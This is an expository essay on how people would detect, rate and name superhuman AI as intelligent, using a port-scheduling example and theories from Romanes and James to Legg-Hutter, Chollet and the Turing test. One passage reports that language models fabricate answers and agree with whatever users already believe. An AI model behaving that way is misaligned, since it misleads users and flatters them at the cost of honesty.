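# Whether and how superhuman AI systems would be recognised as intelligent

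## What does it mean to recognise a superhuman system as intelligent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks in which people rely on intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or planning a delivery route. Machines have outperformed every living person at some of these tasks for decades. Whether people regard such a machine as intelligent depends partly on how much of its behaviour they can see and what they mean by the word. A pocket calculator beats every accountant at long division, but hardly anyone calls it intelligent. People might also not call a system intelligent even if it beat them at almost everything. They might not even notice it if its behaviour looked enough like an ordinary process.

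"Recognition" therefore covers three judgements. Detection is judging that a process is intelligent at all, rating is judging how able it is, and naming is agreeing that the word "intelligent" applies to it. People can get any one of these wrong while getting another right.

### Three people at a port

Suppose a large container port puts a program in charge of its traffic. The program decides which ship takes which berth and when, which tugs go out, and which lorries may enter. In its first year, the average wait for a berth falls from nine hours to four.

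One morning the system leaves a berth empty for fifty minutes while a ship lies at anchor outside, because a tanker with a deeper draught is two hours away, can come in only at high tide, and will need the same tugs. A lorry driver queuing at the gate doesn't know about the tanker. He concludes that the system has frozen, or that the port runs on a fixed timetable with a gap in it. He sees the port as machinery, much like traffic lights, so he never asks how clever it is. He may even know that waiting times have fallen, but he attributes that to the new cranes.

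The harbour master, who did the scheduling herself for twenty years, has no such trouble detecting the program's intelligence. She has watched it change its plan when fog came in, and change it differently when the fog coincided with a strike at the rail terminal. She does have trouble rating it. The program schedules better than she does, but she cannot say how much better, because she has no superior plan to compare with its own. The four-hour figure does not help much, because it may be the shortest wait that the tides and cranes allow, or a better program might get it down to two. Some of the decisions she cannot follow may also be blunders that the rest of the plan happened to absorb.

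Then an auditor comes to value the port. He has something like a rating for the program, because consultants tested it against the best human schedulers over a hundred simulated weeks and it won ninety-eight. He accepts the result but still writes that the program is not intelligent, because it only searches through schedules and keeps the cheapest. He and the harbour master could agree on every fact about the port and still disagree about whether the program is intelligent.

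The driver needs to see the plan respond to things that a timetable would ignore. The harbour master needs a measure that still works above her own level of ability. More observation of the port would not help the auditor, because he disputes the definition of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) counts a system as intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach goals in the environment where it operates. The auditor is mistaken by that standard, though he may be right if intelligence requires understanding. He may also be showing the "AI effect", the habit of no longer treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, but *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) allows that people may revise their tests just because they understand intelligence better.

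*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "intelligence" as a label for a "loose cluster of abilities", the ones that let humans build Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider, and adds that very little will rest on the term. That seems right for anyone estimating what a system could do. The auditor's refusal to call the program intelligent is harmless as long as readers also see the record of the ninety-eight weeks. It becomes a problem when a later manager, who has seen only the auditor's conclusion, takes "not intelligent" to mean "not able" and supervises the program as he would a timetable.

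### Superhuman, savant, general, superintelligent

A system is superhuman at a task if it does that task better than the best people do. It may still be unable to do other tasks. The port program, for example, is superhuman at berth scheduling but cannot play draughts. Writers on AI call such systems "narrow", and the standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Likewise, Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with a chessboard in plain view of its camera.

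Many current AI systems are neither narrow nor much like people. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls them "savant systems", meaning that they have extreme strengths and significant deficits at once. She counts a creature as generally intelligent if it integrates material across senses and subjects and responds flexibly to new situations, a broad definition that includes dogs and octopuses. In her view, large language models qualify too. They have skills no human has, such as producing a ten-page paper in seconds, but also failings that normal adults mostly lack, such as fabricating answers or agreeing with whatever the user already believes.

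*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) applies "savant" to any computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, a definition that includes pocket calculators. Schneider uses the word for broader systems. Her sense is more useful for the problem of recognition, because a broad system with large gaps gives observers plenty of evidence both that it is intelligent and that it is not. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, the word has also been used as a label for autistic people, many of whom object to it.

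"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed definition, and many arguments about whether it has arrived are about which definition to use. Google DeepMind defines it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Schneider describes a stricter notion, "strict AGI", which requires a system's behaviour on cognitive tasks to be indistinguishable from a normal human's. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* says it is hard to see how today's AI is not already general. It says people coined "AGI" for what they had previously called "AI", after engineers started using the older term for handwriting readers and chess programs. The same chatbot can therefore count as AGI by Antikythera's standard and fail Schneider's, partly because it does some tasks too well to pass for a normal human.

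At the far end is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The mathematician I. J. Good had described an "ultraintelligent machine" in similar terms in 1965, and concluded that it could design still better machines. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for exceptions. For example, Sotos charts a hypothetical superintelligence that exceeds people in seventeen of twenty domains.

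### Why there may be no humanlike stage

The terms "narrow AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" suggest a single scale of intelligence, with narrow AI below human level, AGI at it and superintelligence above. If so, a machine would be roughly like us for a while before it surpassed us, and that would be a good time to recognise it as intelligent.

AI systems can become superhuman without ever having a human-like mix of abilities. In a made-up example, people score 10 on each of three tasks: recalling published facts, judging what will bore a reader, and keeping a year-long project on course. An early system scores 50, 2 and 3, its successor scores 60, 8 and 9, and the one after that scores 80, 20 and 15. The last system beats people on all three tasks, but none of the systems has a person's even scores. It is also unclear when the machines reached "human level". The early system was already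 there if the test is the average score, which was about 18, but only the last system was if the test is the weakest score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no single scale of intelligence for machines to climb. There are a great many possible goals and environments and no privileged way to weight them, so for any formula that yields one overall score, another formula about equally plausible will yield a very different one. Even if there were a single scale, a machine would have to pass through the intermediate scores to reach the top, but it would not have to become humanlike along the way.

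Schneider argues that to turn a chatbot into strict AGI, its makers would have to fix its deficits and also cripple its superhuman recall, and she sees no reason anyone would do that just to meet a definition. Brains and computers also have different limits. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists constraints on the brain, including cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory capacity, some or all of which need not apply to an artificial system.

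Developers train their systems on human writing and measure them against human performance. This probably pulls the machines towards a human profile, but mostly by raising their low scores, since it gives nobody a reason to reduce the high ones. A trial from November 2026 fits that pattern. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a professor of entrepreneurship describes early use of Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and reports that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or fabrications. When he asked it to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it produced a website in which he found no major mistakes, but the first version was joyless and the model did not detect this. It also wrote a research paper on company filing fees that ran to 182 pages, because each round of criticism added an analysis and nothing was ever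 removed. Few human experts with the model's strengths would have submitted that paper. The professor defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and he judges that the model has "almost" reached it. This is one user's experience with tasks that he chose, so it cannot establish a general profile.

The strongest systems of late 2026 do the kind of work that once took specialists months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check each step. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 to Fable's 65 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026).

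So the problem of recognition is partly about products already on sale, and the harbour master's difficulty has real counterparts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. That same month, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show abilities that are impressive but far below what benchmarks and forecasts imply. Both sides assume that the systems are able but disagree about how able, even with far more data than any harbour master has.

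### Crediting too little and crediting too much

Under-attribution means crediting a system with less intelligence than it has, and over-attribution means crediting it with more. The lorry driver under-attributes. A visitor would over-attribute if the port really did run on a fixed timetable and they saw foresight in every lucky arrival. People are known to be prone to over-attribution when machines produce language. The tendency to read understanding into quite simple programs is called the "ELIZA effect", after a 1960s chatbot.

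An observer who tries harder to avoid one of these errors becomes more likely to make the other, unless the evidence also improves. For example, an inspector might visit ports and score each traffic system from 0 to 10 on how well its behaviour adapts to events. Timetables score between 1 and 6, since a lucky one can look adaptive for a week. Intelligent schedulers score between 4 and 9, since in calm weather they have little to adapt to. If the inspector requires a 7 to call a system intelligent, she rejects every timetable but also every scheduler that scores 4, 5 or 6. If she lowers the threshold to 4, she recognises every scheduler but also calls some timetables intelligent. To reduce both errors she needs a better test, such as a visit during a storm, when the two sets of scores should overlap less.

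Her results also depend on how common intelligent schedulers are. If only five ports in a hundred have one, and a fifth of the timetables score 4 or more, the lower bar leads her to credit five schedulers correctly and nineteen timetables wrongly. This supports a stricter bar if intelligent schedulers are rare. The argument weakens as they become more common, and an inspector whose experience is mostly with timetables may be slow to notice the change. The choice of bar should also take into account the consequences of each error. A port that under-attributes intelligence may leave a very capable program unsupervised, while one that over-attributes it may defer to a program that is making a serious mistake.

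In *Acentric Intelligence*, Aliman writes that people who expect superintelligence soon risk overestimating algorithms, while their opponents risk underestimating them. This is partly right, but one person can make both errors about a savant system, for example by trusting its taste because its facts are good and dismissing its mathematics because its jokes are bad. Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace both errors to judging the whole system by one task. Sceptics do this after a single bizarre failure, and enthusiasts after a single IQ test. Language models can already beat the human average on such a test, but no one has shown that they cope with the range of situations people cope with.

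### Consciousness and moral standing are other questions

A system is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. It has moral standing if its interests count for its own sake, so that someone could wrong it. Being good at achieving goals does not imply either. The port program might schedule ships better than any human without experiencing anything. A newborn baby has experiences and moral standing despite having little ability to achieve goals.

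People associate intelligence with feeling partly because the two tend to occur together in the animals they know. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that this link may fail in "strange intelligence", their term for intelligence whose pattern of abilities and failures is unlike that of humans. If intelligence matters morally in itself, a very unfamiliar system might deserve moral consideration that we would be slow to recognise. If intelligence matters only as a sign of something else, such as sentience, it may be useless as a sign in these systems.

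Aliman rejects the separation and treats intelligence, creativity and consciousness as outward forms of one phenomenon, which in Aliman's view no algorithm can have. If that were correct, detecting intelligence would mean detecting consciousness, and a superintelligent program would be impossible. But the argument depends heavily on the postulates of Aliman's own theory, and Aliman describes the short paper as written for self-education. The argument also gives little reason to deny that the port program schedules well.

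Recognition, as defined by the three judgements, concerns only intelligence. If the auditor's real reason for not calling the program intelligent is that it feels nothing, he may be right about its feelings, but he has answered a question about consciousness. Ships now wait four hours instead of nine, whether or not the program feels anything.

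## Can intelligence be defined as making good choices in an environment?

The auditor refused to call the port program intelligent because it only searches through schedules and keeps the cheapest. But for more than a century, some writers have held that intelligence is choosing well among alternatives. This definition is attractive for judging machines because an observer can apply it to behaviour without knowing what the machine is made of or whether it feels anything. It works fairly well for telling an intelligent process from a mechanical one, and for comparing two systems at a specified job. It works much less well for scoring a system's overall intelligence with one number, because the score depends on which environments people include and how much weight they give each.

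### Choice as the sign of a mind

The idea grew out of Victorian arguments about animals. George Romanes, a biologist who worked with Charles Darwin, wanted to know which animals have minds, and could judge only by their behaviour. Forsdyke, in *Mind*, reproduces the passage of *Animal Intelligence* (1882) in which Romanes sets out his test. Romanes sees no mind in rivers and winds, partly because they always do the same thing in the same circumstances, whereas a creature with a mind should appear to choose.

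Apparent choice turned out to be too weak a sign. If an injury cuts the nerves between a man's brain and his legs, his feet still jerk away when someone tickles them, though he is unaware of it. This is reflex action, in which inherited machinery produces a set response to a set stimulus. An animal that acted only by reflex might still look purposeful. Romanes therefore asked whether the animal learns from its own experience to make new adjustments or change old ones. He argued that heredity could not have provided in advance for changes within one animal's lifetime.

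This argument overlooks that heredity can supply a mechanism for forming habits, even though it cannot supply each new habit in advance. An engineer can supply such a mechanism too, so a learning program would pass the behavioural part of the test. It would still fail the test as a whole, because Romanes also required a living organism, reasoning that rivers and winds are too different in kind from his own body. An observer who keeps that condition will not recognise a computer as intelligent, no matter what it does.

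The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), offered a test that does not depend on learning. He compares iron filings, which fly towards a magnet, with Romeo, who heads just as directly for Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it and never go round, but Romeo will climb a wall or find another way past it. Romeo changes his path to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path, whether or not that happens to lead to the magnet. James draws the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which explores until it finds its way down and out beneath the rim.

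For James, the mark of a mind is that it pursues future ends and chooses the means to them. An experimenter can test for this by blocking the usual route and seeing whether the system reaches the same end by another. James reports that if an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Two of James's contemporaries took this as evidence of purpose, since a trigger that fires the right leg should have no effect on the left, but James declines to say whether they were right.

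Romanes's and James's tests can give different results for the same system. Suppose the port's engineers switch off the program's learning once it goes into service. When fog closes the northern channel, the program still finds a new plan, so it passes James's test. A pilot who watches it for a year sees no improvement, so by Romanes's standard its behaviour might all be reflex. James's test is the better guide here, since a system can be very capable without improving, just as a person who can no longer form new memories may still play good chess.

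### Selection, measured in bits

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), treated choice as something that can be measured. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argues that correct answers are easy to produce. A child who doodles symbols at random will eventually write cos²x + sin²x = 1. That equation has thirteen symbols, and if each could be any of 50, there are about 2^73 possible strings. Even so, Ashby calculates that if the left and right turns of the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air are read as a binary code, they spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. We don't credit the air with knowing trigonometry, because it spells out false equations just as readily. As the child learns mathematics, she writes fewer equations, and more of them are true. Ashby concluded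 that we admire a genius for selecting ideas, since anything can generate them.

One bit of selection halves the number of options. Finding the one good option among 1,024 takes ten halvings, or 10 bits. If four of the 1,024 options are equally good, finding one of them takes only 8 bits. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of total options to acceptable ones.

The amount of selection depends on how many options the chooser has. Ashby imagines hesitating between two plumbers, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit, but a secretary who then looks up Green's number selects it from a directory of 50,000, which takes 15.6 bits. Six ships waiting at a port can be assigned to six free berths in 720 ways, so finding the best arrangement takes about 9.5 bits.

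Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence*, a dictionary entry that builds on Ashby's definition, requires choices to be better than chance. A blind guess finds the one good option among 1,024 about once in a thousand attempts, so a single success could still be luck. Two such guesses in a row both succeed about once in a million attempts. An observer therefore needs to see several good choices before crediting a system with intelligence, preferably with many options each time.

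Ashby used this reasoning to answer the objection, still made today, that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select and so can never outdo its designer. He compared the designer to a stoker, whose muscles could never turn the wheels of a factory but whose shovelling releases the energy that does. Similarly, a gardener who chooses a sieve does not pick out the stones one by one. A designer can make a small selection, by specifying what will count as a solution, and leave the large selection to the machine. Ashby's example was the Homeostat, four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another. Whenever four needles strayed from the centre, the device kept switching to new settings from a table of random numbers until the needles came to rest. The table held about 300,000 combinations, and the designer had not worked out which would restore the balance.

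So "it only does what its programmers told it to do" is a poor reason to deny that a system is intelligent or more able than its programmers. The auditor described the port program accurately, and he was describing selection.

But the number of bits does not show how the selection was made. A burglar who tries 1,024 keys one after another makes the same ten-bit selection as a locksmith who looks at the lock and takes the right key from the rack. The Homeostat worked like the burglar. Most people would say the locksmith was cleverer, but Ashby's measure does not capture the difference.

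### Spending less and learning faster

In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) treats intelligence as a property of actions. If two agents have the same goal and the same information, the more intelligent is the one that reaches the goal using fewer resources, such as energy. His example is retrieving a ball that someone has kicked over a fence. The direct route is best because it takes the least energy, unless the ball has landed in an angry neighbour's garden. Then it may be wiser to watch for a while or to take a longer route that gives some cover.

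A bystander who doesn't know about the neighbour will think the longer route is stupid. The lorry driver had the same problem when he saw an empty berth and didn't know about the tanker. Lawrence's definition also works only when observers know that two agents have the same goal and information, and observers rarely know this. Agents may also save different resources. Suppose a fast planner finds a route in two seconds using 500 joules, while a frugal planner finds the same route in twenty seconds using 50. Which planner is more intelligent depends on whether time or energy is scarcer.

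*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as a different kind of efficiency, that of acquiring new skills, given what the system knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Suppose two programs are put to work at an unfamiliar port and each brings the average wait down to four hours. One needed three weeks of traffic to learn the job and the other needed ten million simulated years. They are now equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the quick learner is far more intelligent. His definition is much like Romanes's test, except that it depends on how fast the system learns as well as whether it does.

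According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Chollet complains that AI researchers waver between two ideas of intelligence: success at particular tasks and the ability to adapt to new ones. They compare this to psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning). Their own definition covers both, since a system that succeeds only after practice has still succeeded. They add that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to weigh one against the other.

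Chollet's definition gives people a principled reason to withhold the word "intelligent" from a superhuman system, because the system may have needed an enormous amount of practice to acquire its skill. That is a fair judgement about learning, but it is little help in predicting how well the system will do tomorrow at the jobs it has already mastered. A harbour master whose port depends on those jobs has more reason to care about how well they will be done than about how the system learned them.

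### Adding up every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most ambitious version of the definition in 2007, as a measure for people, animals and machines. Dominitz and Manski (2025) quote its central sentence in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Legg and Hutter make this precise by treating behaviour as an exchange between an agent and its environment. The environment supplies an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) gives the example of a video game, where the observation is the picture on the screen, the action is a button press and the reward is the change in the score. The reward could also stand for gold from a mine or ratings on a website.

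Alexander also proves that no single environment is enough, at least when chance plays no part. Let an agent play one game and write down its moves. Then build a second agent that ignores the screen and presses the same buttons in the same order. It earns exactly the same reward. At the port, a timetable that copied the program's schedule for one particular week would have done as well as the program in that week, and would probably do badly in the next. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore covers all the environments that a computer could simulate:

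Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its intelligence, and Σ is the sum over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in an environment, which is the average total it would earn over many runs, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024.

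The sum needs some such weighting because it covers infinitely many environments and would otherwise usually be infinite. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest description of a thing, though an approximation might be good enough. The more serious problem is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

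Suppose there are only two environments, a draughts board and a vegetable garden. In a programming language with ready-made commands for boards and pieces, the description of the board takes 2 bits and that of the garden takes 5. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) Agent X earns the full reward of 1 on the board and nothing in the garden, and agent Y does the reverse. X comes out eight times as intelligent as Y. Rewriting the descriptions in a language with ready-made commands for soil and weather swaps their lengths, so Y comes out eight times as intelligent as X.

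| Language | Weight of A | Weight of B | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards and pieces | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Soil and weather | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1/4 |

Y is now eight times as intelligent as X, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of language can greatly change an environment's weight in the formula, which is 2 to the power of minus the length of the environment's shortest description. A defender of the formula might reply that the difference is limited, because a programmer can always write a translator from one general-purpose language to another, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two languages never differ by more than the length of the translator. But a difference of 100 bits, though trivial for a description a million bits long, divides the environment's weight by 2^100, a number with 31 digits.

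Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this problem affects the full theory and not just toy cases. Any agent that a computer could run, even a machine that only ever presses one button, scores close to the maximum in some language. Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score in the language it was built for, but close to the lowest in some others. Leike and Hutter got these results by choosing a language in which the shortest description belongs to a world where any departure from a given agent's habits ends all reward for ever. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. It may be that only contrived languages have this effect and all the natural ones roughly agree, but defending the measure this way would require a definition of "natural" that does not depend on what people find natural.

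The economists Dominitz and Manski would object to the weights even if everyone used the same language. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones. They add that people differ enormously over what "simple" means, and guess that superintelligent machines might too. This is a good objection if the weights are supposed to represent how likely a system is to meet each environment. It is weaker if the weights are only a convention for adding up an infinite list, but then the final score is also a convention.

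Alexander tries to do without weights. He treats the environments as voters, each of which supports whichever agent earns more reward there. If there are finitely many environments, Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections, implies that any voting rule that meets two mild conditions lets a single voter decide. That would mean testing agents in just one environment, which his own proof rules out. With infinitely many environments, some rules avoid this, but mathematicians can prove that they exist without being able to write one down. There are also many such rules, so somebody would still have to choose one.

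### When is a choice good?

Dominitz and Manski prefer to begin with decision theory, the mathematical study of choosing under uncertainty. The chooser has a set of possible actions, a set of states the world might be in, and a number for how good each action would be in each state. She does not know which state the world is in.

For example, the harbour master might have three plans for tonight. The tight plan gives an average wait of three hours in calm weather and nine in a storm. The loose plan gives five hours in calm weather and six in a storm. The old plan gives six hours in calm weather and nine in a storm. The old plan is never better than the tight plan and is sometimes worse, so choosing it would be a mistake. Decision theorists say that the tight plan "dominates" the old one. Neither the tight plan nor the loose plan dominates the other, so the better choice depends on how likely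 a storm is and how much harm a nine-hour wait would do. People who agree on the likelihood of a storm may still disagree about the harm.

Dominitz and Manski report that researchers largely agree on eliminating dominated actions, but that there is no single best way of choosing among the rest. So some choices are bad by any standard, while others are bad only to someone with different forecasts or priorities. If a system chooses the old plan, and an observer knows that it had the figures and was aiming for short waits, the observer has evidence against its intelligence. An observer who would have chosen the tight plan has no such evidence when the system chooses the loose one, because the system may have a better weather forecast.

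### Thermostats, bacteria and crowds

A thermostat uses information about the temperature to reach a goal, so by this definition it is slightly intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this kind of consequence. They say that even the simplest thing that can use information to achieve goals will succeed in some environments, but no finite thing will succeed in all of them. They conclude that general intelligence is a matter of degree. The thermostat has very little of it. It selects only between "on" and "off", which is one bit at a time, and if somebody disconnects the boiler, it keeps sending the signal to switch it on.

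Bacteria are a harder case. Wakeling and Bak (2001), in *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, describe how *E. coli* looks for food. If it senses glucose nearby, it moves towards it. If not, it flips over, travels some way in a random direction and tries again. A bacterium that met a barrier would probably get round it eventually, so it would do better than the filings on James's test, although the routine involves no learning. Wakeling and Bak consider it an intelligent response to the problem of finding food. They also claim that there is no difference at a conceptual level between the bacterium and us, because both have a system for coping with their own surroundings. That goes too far, since people cope with vastly more kinds of problem, and that range is a large part of what "intelligent" means.

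A definition that includes bacteria makes it easy to decide whether something is intelligent at all, because almost anything with a feedback loop qualifies. Such a broad definition does little harm when the task is recognising superhuman systems, though some people will think it makes the word meaningless. The lorry driver went wrong because he had not noticed that the port program was responding to tankers and tides, not because he set the bar for intelligence too high.

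Wakeling and Bak also hold that intelligence exists only in the context of an environment, and their experiment illustrates this. They simulated agents playing a game in which everyone chooses one of two groups each turn and whoever is in the smaller group wins. Each agent was a small neural network that could see the results of the last few turns and weakened the connections that had led it to lose. In one trial, 251 agents had memories of between one and eight turns. Over 20,000 turns, every agent won less than half the time, so they would all have done better to toss a coin. Agents with the same memory tended to make the same choice, which tended to put them in the larger group.

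In another trial, Wakeling and Bak put a single agent with a three-turn memory among 250 agents with two-turn memories. It chose the winning side about 99.8% of the time. Someone who saw only that trial would think the agent was brilliant, but agents of the same design had done worse than chance in the mixed crowd. Extra memory did not always help, either. An agent that remembered eight turns did no better than chance against 250 that remembered four, because its middle layer had only 48 neurons to handle 256 possible histories. A rating for any of these agents would mean very little without a description of the agents it played against.

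### Is a caused action a choice?

Another objection is that a computer program never chooses anything, because its code and inputs fix what it will do. James describes a version of this from the German philosopher Otto Liebmann, who argued that a machine obeys the same mechanical laws whether it runs well or badly. In Liebmann's view, a clock cannot notice that it is slow and try to correct itself, whereas a man who says "twice four are two" can notice his mistake. Radio-controlled clocks now do something similar by comparing their time with a broadcast signal and resetting themselves if the two differ. Such a clock presumably has no feeling of having been wrong, but every step of the correction has an ordinary physical cause.

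In this definition, choosing is one way behaviour can be caused. The port program's code compares possible schedules against a goal, and the result determines what happens to the ships. If the tides had been different, the same code would have produced a different schedule to meet the same goal. The filings do not compare options or adjust their movement to meet a goal.

Romanes deliberately left open whether mental adjustments are as mechanical as reflexes, and pointed instead to how variable and hard to predict they are. But unpredictability is not a good sign of choice. A roulette wheel is unpredictable but doesn't select anything. An engineer could predict every decision the port program makes by running a copy on the same data, and this would not make the decisions any worse.

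It is harder to say what the goal is. If observers may pick the goal afterwards, they can count any behaviour as success, since they could say that the filings' goal was to press against the card. To use James's test fairly, an observer has to name the goal first, then block the path and see what happens. This is easy with a frog that needs air. With a machine unlike any animal, observers may guess the wrong goal and think the system keeps failing when it is doing what it is for, especially if it responds to things they cannot perceive.

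### Can one scale rank every intelligence?

Even if observers get the goals right, they still have to decide how much each environment matters, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that people do this in their own favour. Humans can achieve their goals in very few places, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea, interstellar space or the middle of the sky. We also cannot detect electrical fields in water, or hover in the air while dodging softballs. Marking down a language model because its server is in a desert with no power supply would be as unfair as a dolphin marking us down for how we manage in the sea.

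Oudeyer makes a similar case from biology in the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021). Ants solve problems of extreme climate and chemistry that people are very bad at, and some animals find their way by smell in places where eyes are useless. He argues that each kind of intelligence suits its own environment, that there is no natural order among them, and that human intelligence "is not general at all".

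The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. It points out that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years.

That conclusion does not follow. If a person scores 10 on each of two abilities and a machine scores 15 and 80, the machine has the higher average under any positive weights. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would score higher than people under almost any weighting of the "domains of interest", though people decide which domains those are. The Technium's essay also argues that engineering trade-offs prevent any single mind from being the best at everything. But a system could be worse than a more specialised mind at every task and still be better than people at all of them, unless human brains are already close to the best compromise available.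 The essay gives no good evidence that they are.

The choice of weights matters most for savant systems. If the machine scored 3 on the first ability and 80 on the second, it would be far ahead if the two were weighted equally, but behind if the first counted for more than about nine-tenths of the total.

People who defend a single scale can reply that abilities often go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a general factor explained this. Psychologists have since found the same pattern many times in mental tests. When abilities are strongly correlated, the weight given to each makes little difference to the ranking. A teacher who ranks a class mostly on mathematics will get much the same order as one who ranks it mostly on French. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like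 Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests. They found a general factor in these models too, and models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the rest.

This is a serious challenge to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because they say that a single scale loses information only to the extent that the correlations are weak, and how weak they are has to be measured. They answer that a correlation in one kind of system need not hold in another, so even if skill at IQ puzzles goes with a wider set of abilities in humans, it may not in other systems. They also doubt that, even in humans, vision, grasping or responding to emotional cues belongs to the same underlying ability as verbal puzzles, and they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people have a number of separate strengths.

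Language models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text, so it is not surprising that their scores rise together. A chess engine, a self-driving car and the port program would fail every written test given to the 591 models, despite being very good at their own tasks. A single score is therefore reasonable for ranking chatbots against each other, but much less reliable for ranking a chatbot against a person. It would help least with an unfamiliar kind of superhuman system, whose abilities might be correlated in ways nobody has seen.

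There seems to be no neutral way to weight environments. Weighting them by their volume on Earth would favour deep-sea creatures, and weighting them by number of inhabitants would favour bacteria. Oudeyer's solution is to stop claiming generality and instead talk about "human-like intelligence", testing machines for it in the fast-changing social world that people live in.

A port's managers can do something similar on a smaller scale. They can weight calm days, storms and rail strikes by how often they happen and how much each hour of waiting costs, and publish those weights next to the program's score. A fishing harbour considering the same program could then substitute its own weights, and might find that the program was worse than the person who does the job now.

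## Why do people still dispute that today's AI systems are intelligent?

People disagree about chatbots in much the same way as in the imaginary case of the port and its auditor. Some researchers say that human-level AI has already arrived, while others regard the same systems as statistics about words. Better tests of ability would settle part of this dispute, but much of it would remain whatever the results. People also disagree about what "intelligent" means, and about whether a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent because of how it works.

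### Turing's conversation test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then has to say which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Turing meant passing to be sufficient but not necessary for intelligence. A machine that played brilliant chess but could not talk would fail, but that would be very little evidence that it lacked intelligence.

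*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) reports that Turing was happy to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence until two critics, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, objected in 1949. They thought chess unimpressive because it follows fixed rules, and they wanted to see a machine master human language. Turing's imitation game met that demand by testing machines through conversation.

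Turing also wanted judges who were not experts on machines. In 1948 he had written that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person may think a machine intelligent while another does not, because the other has found out the rules of its behaviour, as the port's auditor has. Gonçalves concludes that Turing expected experts to explain intelligence away, and that he wanted a pass to mark a change in how the public saw machines.

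In a 1951 broadcast, Turing also warned that it would be cheating to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically grew into a form its makers had planned. He called this "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine".

### What happened when a machine passed

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a simpler version of the Turing test, in which each judge talked for five minutes to one partner, either a person or a program. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They correctly identified real people only 67% of the time.

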